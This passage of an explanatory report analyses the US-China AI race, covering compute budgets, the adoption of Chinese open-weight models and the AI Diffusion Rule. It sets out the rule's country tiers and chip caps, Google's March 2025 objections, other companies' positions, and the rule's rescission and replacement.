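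A shortage of compute could also produce what Hassabis calls a mindset. Researchers find new methods by running experiments, which require compute. According to spending figures that Denain and Wu collected for Epoch AI, OpenAI had about $4.5 billion of research compute in 2024, excluding final training runs, compared with roughly $190 million for Z.ai and $110 million for MiniMax. The periods don't match exactly, and Alibaba can afford more than either, but a laboratory with a twentieth of OpenAI's budget has good reason to look for savings and to work on ideas that others have already shown to work. Chan says Chinese laboratories put efficiency at the centre of their research "largely out of necessity".

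Google keeps its largest models closed and releases only small ones openly. Hassabis told the Y Combinator audience that one reason is that nobody has enough spare compute to build two different models at the largest size. A company with far fewer chips than Google must give up more projects.

The history of the transformer is the best argument for Hassabis's view. Google's researchers trained their largest version in 2017 in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. DeepSeek has had thousands of better chips for years, so a lack of hardware cannot have stopped it from trying ideas of that size. But finding out which of many promising small experiments still work in a large model takes much more compute. Hassabis may be right that Chinese companies take fewer risks in research than their resources allow. He has not shown that this caution matters more than access to chips, and the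 budgets suggest that the two are hard to separate.

### Who uses the models

Porat was the only one of the three who said China might lead in using AI, and later evidence supports her. Chan told the committee that Beijing cares less about AGI than about getting AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular family. Qwen's users include the American company Airbnb, whose chief executive has said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen because it is fast, capable and cheap.

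Downloads are an imperfect measure because they count developers who try a model once as well as those who build a business on it. American companies still earn far more from AI, because they charge for most of their best models. Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, nevertheless considers adoption the most important part of the competition. He thinks that whether V4 had caught up with American models was the wrong question, and that a six-month lead in quality is worth less if much of the world builds its products on Chinese models.

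### What the argument implies for export controls

Hassabis's argument is compatible with both strict and loose export controls. If mindset stops Chinese laboratories from inventing, selling them more chips will not give them the next transformer, and controls do little to protect the American lead in invention. But companies that follow known methods still need chips to train large models and run them for users, so controls could slow China in both. Someone who believes that Chinese engineers can reproduce almost any method within six months might even decide that chips are the one advantage the United States can keep.

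The estimate of the lead doesn't settle whether to keep the export controls either. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which profits from selling the chips, has also said the American lead is not substantial. Chan, who thinks the lead is several months or more, wants to keep the controls but use them selectively. He told the committee they had slowed Chinese AI in the near term, but had also pushed Beijing to build a chip industry that does not depend on the United States.

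Dario Amodei of Anthropic took a much harder line that same January, a week after BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said at Davos, in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He called the sales a big mistake with "incredible national security implications". Hassabis has made no known public statement for or against selling chips to China. His view that mindset matters more than chips is a judgment about Chinese research and does not imply a position on chip sales.

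He has been much more open about wanting countries to cooperate on safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, he told Axios that rules for AI have "to be international", because otherwise nations will compete. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes him counting the Chinese labs among those who will decide how AGI turns out. In the same piece, he called for more international coordination, though he thought geopolitics made it very hard.

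At Stanford, Hassabis described two simultaneous races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. He compared them to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer that takes extra time to make a model safer loses ground to one that does not. He still hoped for some cooperation, because nobody wants a catastrophe. On 1 December 2026 he backed a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the risks of AI that improves itself with little human instruction. He called for human oversight and for safety standards that change as the technology does, and said he looked forward to working with governments, according to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

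## Google's case against the AI Diffusion Rule

Google's clearest objection to US export controls was to the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly affected countries other than China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1 and President Biden left office. BIS already restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The new rule would also have limited how many chips most other countries could buy and how much of their own equipment American cloud providers could install abroad.

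### Three groups of countries

In the official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials pointed to Chinese companies that had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, in countries outside the controls. They responded by requiring a licence for advanced chips everywhere, with different terms for three groups of countries:

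| Group | Countries | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence for companies based in the group, if the buyer certifies that it will meet certain conditions |
| Middle group | All countries outside the other two groups, such as Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then denial |
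| Countries of concern | China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes | Presumption of denial, as before |

BIS capped each middle-group country at a total of 790 million units of total processing performance from 2025 to 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the cap as 50,000 advanced GPUs. A government that promised to protect the chips could get its country's cap raised to as much as twice that amount.

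Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called this approach an admission that enforcement has practical limits. BIS cannot watch every data centre in the world, but if fewer spare chips are in circulation, fewer can reach China. Harithas thought the rule was also meant to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier.

The caps would not have stopped a company from training a model like DeepSeek's V3. Each buyer in the middle group could receive about 1,700 H100s per calendar year without a licence. DeepSeek had used 2,048 comparable chips for V3, and a company in Poland could have bought that many by ordering some in December and the rest in January. BIS was worried about much larger models. It also required a licence to export the parameters of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly 35 times the compute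 used for V3, but it exempted all open-weight models.

### What an approved cloud provider could build

A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply to become a "universal validated end user". With that status it could build data centres anywhere outside the countries of concern under a single authorisation, instead of applying for a licence each time. In return it had to accept limits on where it put its chips. The conditions published by the Bureau of Industry and Security give three percentages, which work out as follows for an American provider that owns the equivalent of one million H100s:

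| Location | Limit | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the United States | At least 50% | 500,000 or more |
| All middle-group countries together | At most 25% | 250,000 |
| Any single middle-group country | At most 7% | 70,000 |

To use its whole allowance of 250,000 chips, this provider would have to spread them over at least four countries. If it already had 70,000 in Poland and a customer there wanted 30,000 more, it would first have to add almost 400,000 chips elsewhere, for a worldwide total of about 1.43 million including the new chips in Poland. A provider already at the 50% limit would have to add a chip at home for every chip it added abroad.

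The percentages apply to every chip above the BIS performance threshold that a company and its subsidiaries own, whoever designed it. Google would therefore have had to count its more powerful TPUs as well as its Nvidia chips.

Approved companies also had to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. Twice a year they had to report what they had installed at each site. An outside assessor had to certify their security every year, and their server rooms could not have windows. They needed BIS's permission to train a closed model using more than 10²⁶ operations outside the allied countries, but they could still let customers in the middle group use such a model over the internet.

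### The March 2025 submission

Google responded two months later, in March 2025. Its submission, *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), names no author and covers export controls in only two paragraphs.

Google accepts that export controls "can play an important role in supporting national security" if they are carefully designed and leave American businesses access to legitimate markets. It objects to the previous administration's AI export rules, including the AI Diffusion Rule, because they may impose "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Google supports the rule's security goals but fears its effects "may be counterproductive". It promises a more detailed analysis by 15 May, the deadline for comments.

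Google wants the government to give BIS adequate resources and modern tools for enforcement, including AI that can monitor supply chains and help catch smugglers. It also asks for faster licensing, more work with other governments on compliance, and more energy and data centres in the US.

Fortune (2025) concluded that Google did not like the rule at all, which is a little stronger than Google's own wording. In its submission, Google did not ask the administration to withdraw the rule. The headline of EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025) covers only half of the request, since Google wanted lighter obligations for cloud providers but stronger action against smuggling. Google named none of the Biden administration's controls on China, and the word "including" in its submission leaves it unclear whether it objected to any of them.

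Google does not list the burdens or explain what they are disproportionate to. The part of the rule that best fits its complaint is the 50% limit, which applied only to companies with a US headquarters and so put them at a disadvantage to competitors from allied countries. A Japanese or British provider with the same approval had to respect the 25% and 7% limits, but could put most of its chips outside its own country.

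Another possible argument, which Google does not make, comes from the energy section of the submission. Google says there that a lack of new power supply is "the core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term. If a company at the 50% limit could not get electricity for a data centre in Virginia, the limit would also stop it from building one in Warsaw. Google also does not say what share of its compute is abroad, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether the limits would have affected it soon, or at all.

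The paperwork alone would have been a weak complaint. BIS expected the rule to add about 800 filings across all companies. Even at an hour and a half each, the longest time BIS assumes for any of the forms involved, they would take 1,200 hours in total. This estimate excludes the cost of security upgrades and of sales that companies would have had to turn down.

The export section of Google's submission does not mention China. The country comes up only in a passage on patents, where Google notes that US patents granted to Chinese holders rose by more than 30% in a year. The submission never mentions DeepSeek, although Nvidia's record fall was less than seven weeks earlier. Google's case against the rule was about American companies' business in third countries, and it would have been the same if DeepSeek had never released R1.

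### Walker and Porat on foreign markets

Kent Walker had written more openly about China in a Google post on 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's share price fell. He said the United States held only a narrow lead in AI, and he wanted Washington to use trade and export policy to help American companies beat China's "national champions" in building the world's data centres and platforms. He did not mention the AI Diffusion Rule or DeepSeek.

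If American providers cannot build enough in a country, its government and companies may turn to Chinese ones, and the United States would lose both the business and any say over how the country uses AI. The submission does not give this reason. Google came closer to it in a post introducing the submission, which asked for controls that protect national security and also "enable America to export and provide AI services in foreign markets".

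Eight days after BIS issued the rule, Ruth Porat warned in Davos that other governments would go ahead without Washington, which is consistent with this argument. The rule would have tested her prediction in more than a hundred countries.

The strength of Walker's argument depends on what China could have sold these countries. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argues that China had little to sell. By its figures, Huawei's newest chip delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and only about a fifth of the chips of an earlier Huawei model left the factory without defects. Huawei could hardly supply its customers at home, so few governments could have replaced American chips with Chinese ones on a large scale in 2025. Walker's argument is stronger over a longer period, because a country that expects the US to cap its supply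 has a reason to support a Chinese alternative even if the first chips are poor.

### Google's commercial interest

Google rents out computing capacity to customers around the world, so limits on where it can put chips also limit what it can sell. As a chip designer, it had less at stake than Nvidia because in early 2025 it used its TPUs mainly in its own data centres and rented time on them to customers instead of selling them. It therefore had little to lose from a ban on selling chips to China, and could even benefit because the ban hindered DeepSeek, Alibaba and other competitors.

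The March 2025 submission closely matches these interests. Google endorsed the aim of keeping technology from adversaries, which did little harm to its business, and objected to the part of the policy that restricted its own expansion. Google's stake in the outcome is a good reason to want the detailed analysis it promised, though it doesn't make the objection wrong.

The rule could also have helped Google. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) noted that the rule arguably made it easier for a few trusted American companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, to get chips for data centres overseas. Since October 2023, sellers had needed a licence to ship advanced chips to several dozen countries besides China, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia. Under the rule, Google could have replaced many applications with one approval. Local competitors in the middle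 group faced tighter terms. Those without approved status had to share their country's cap of about 50,000 chips, and each one with approved status could have at most about 320,000 in a country by 2027. Some of their customers would probably have rented from Google instead.

### Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Anthropic

Microsoft, whose business is much like Google's, said in January that it was "confident" it could "comply fully" with the rule, as EMEA Tribune reported. By late February its president, Brad Smith, was attacking the rule in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025). His complaint was more concrete than Google's. He had just been in Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centres, using generators made in Indiana, and Polish leaders wanted to know why Washington had put Poland in the second tier.

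Oracle, a smaller cloud provider, had objected before BIS published the rule. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), it complained that BIS was regulating existing data centres retroactively and shrinking the market for American cloud companies. It also checked the government reports BIS cited in its draft and pointed out that they did not describe Portugal as a country of concern. Google could have offered similar evidence in March but did not.

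OpenAI also criticized the rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). But it wanted other, tougher action against China, while Google asked for nothing comparable. Fortune reports that OpenAI suggested a worldwide ban on Huawei's chips and on Chinese models that violate users' privacy.

Anthropic, in which Google is an investor, took the opposite side. It wanted BIS to tighten the limits on the middle group and stop H20 sales to China, Fortune also reports. Anthropic does not rent out data centres, so the location limits would not have cost it sales as they would have cost Google. But it competed with DeepSeek and had its own commercial reasons to want Chinese laboratories short of chips.

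### The defenders' reply

Anthropic's comment to BIS, dated 29 April, is the fullest defence of the rule by an AI company. Anthropic used DeepSeek as evidence, whereas Google had left it out. It cited Liang Wenfeng's estimate that Chinese companies need twice as much compute as American ones to match them, or up to four times as much when they also have to compensate for using data less efficiently. It also cited an Epoch AI analysis that training compute had been growing fivefold a year at American laboratories since late 2021, and threefold at Chinese ones. If a lack of compute is holding China back, the chips that reach it through third countries matter a great deal, and Anthropic warned that a delay would give China time to smuggle more.

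Google agreed that smuggling was a problem but disagreed with the rule's defenders about the remedy. Google wanted a stronger BIS to catch the smugglers. The defenders did not think BIS could catch enough of them, so they wanted fewer chips in the places where smugglers buy. The administration then made Google's remedy harder to carry out. By late April it had cut BIS's budget for the year by 10.5%, according to Export Compliance Daily.

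Defenders of the rule could answer that the burden on cloud providers was partly intended. The White House presented the approved status as a way for trusted companies to expand quickly "while keeping frontier training at home". Anthropic feared that AI infrastructure would go abroad as chip production had, with America's share of the world total falling from 40% in 1990 to 12%. Such a policy is costly for a company that would rather build where power is cheap and permits are quick. Google called the burden "disproportionate", which implies that it outweighs the benefit to security, but its submission gives no estimate of either.

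Later events gave the rule's defenders some support. Southeast Asian data centres rented Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, and the caps would at least have limited the growth of those data centres, because Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were all in the middle group.

### The rescission and what replaced the rule

Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's choice to run BIS, told senators in February 2025 that he had reservations about the rule. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the agency told its enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a formal notice and a replacement.

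Google got more than it had asked for, but it is hard to show that its submission caused that outcome. Export Compliance Daily lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Republican senators and European Union officials among the other critics, and the new administration had little attachment to its predecessor's rule.

The announcement also came two days before Google's detailed analysis was due. The Bureau of Industry and Security's docket for the rule (2025) shows 67 comments but not who sent them, so it does not show whether Google filed one. The March submission therefore remains the main public statement of Google's case, and it does not list the burdens.

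On the day it announced the rescission, BIS also issued guidance on chips used to train AI models. *Trade Compliance Flash*, published by the Washington law firm Miller & Chevalier, argues that the guidance quietly extended "catch-all" controls to cloud providers, and that these controls were potentially broader than the old ones. A catch-all control depends on what a seller knows about the customer and its plans, as well as on the product and the destination. Google therefore faced a duty to investigate its customers instead of a numerical limit it could have planned around.

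The old text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. A copy on CustomsMobile, last checked on 26 August 2026, still included the 50% limit. BIS removed most of the rule only in November 2026, when it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

The November 2026 rule is closer to what Google asked for. It targets compute that reaches Chinese companies, which fits Google's request for controls on "the most pertinent risks", and it exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the US from one of its licence requirements. But cloud providers must now know how much compute their Chinese customers use, and Google's submission, written twenty months earlier, does not address that duty.

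The submission also predates two bills introduced in Congress in 2025. The GAIN AI Act would require chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Google buys many Nvidia chips, so it could benefit from this priority. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. This would support the action against smuggling that Google called for in March 2025, but it could also make Google's data centres abroad more expensive to equip.
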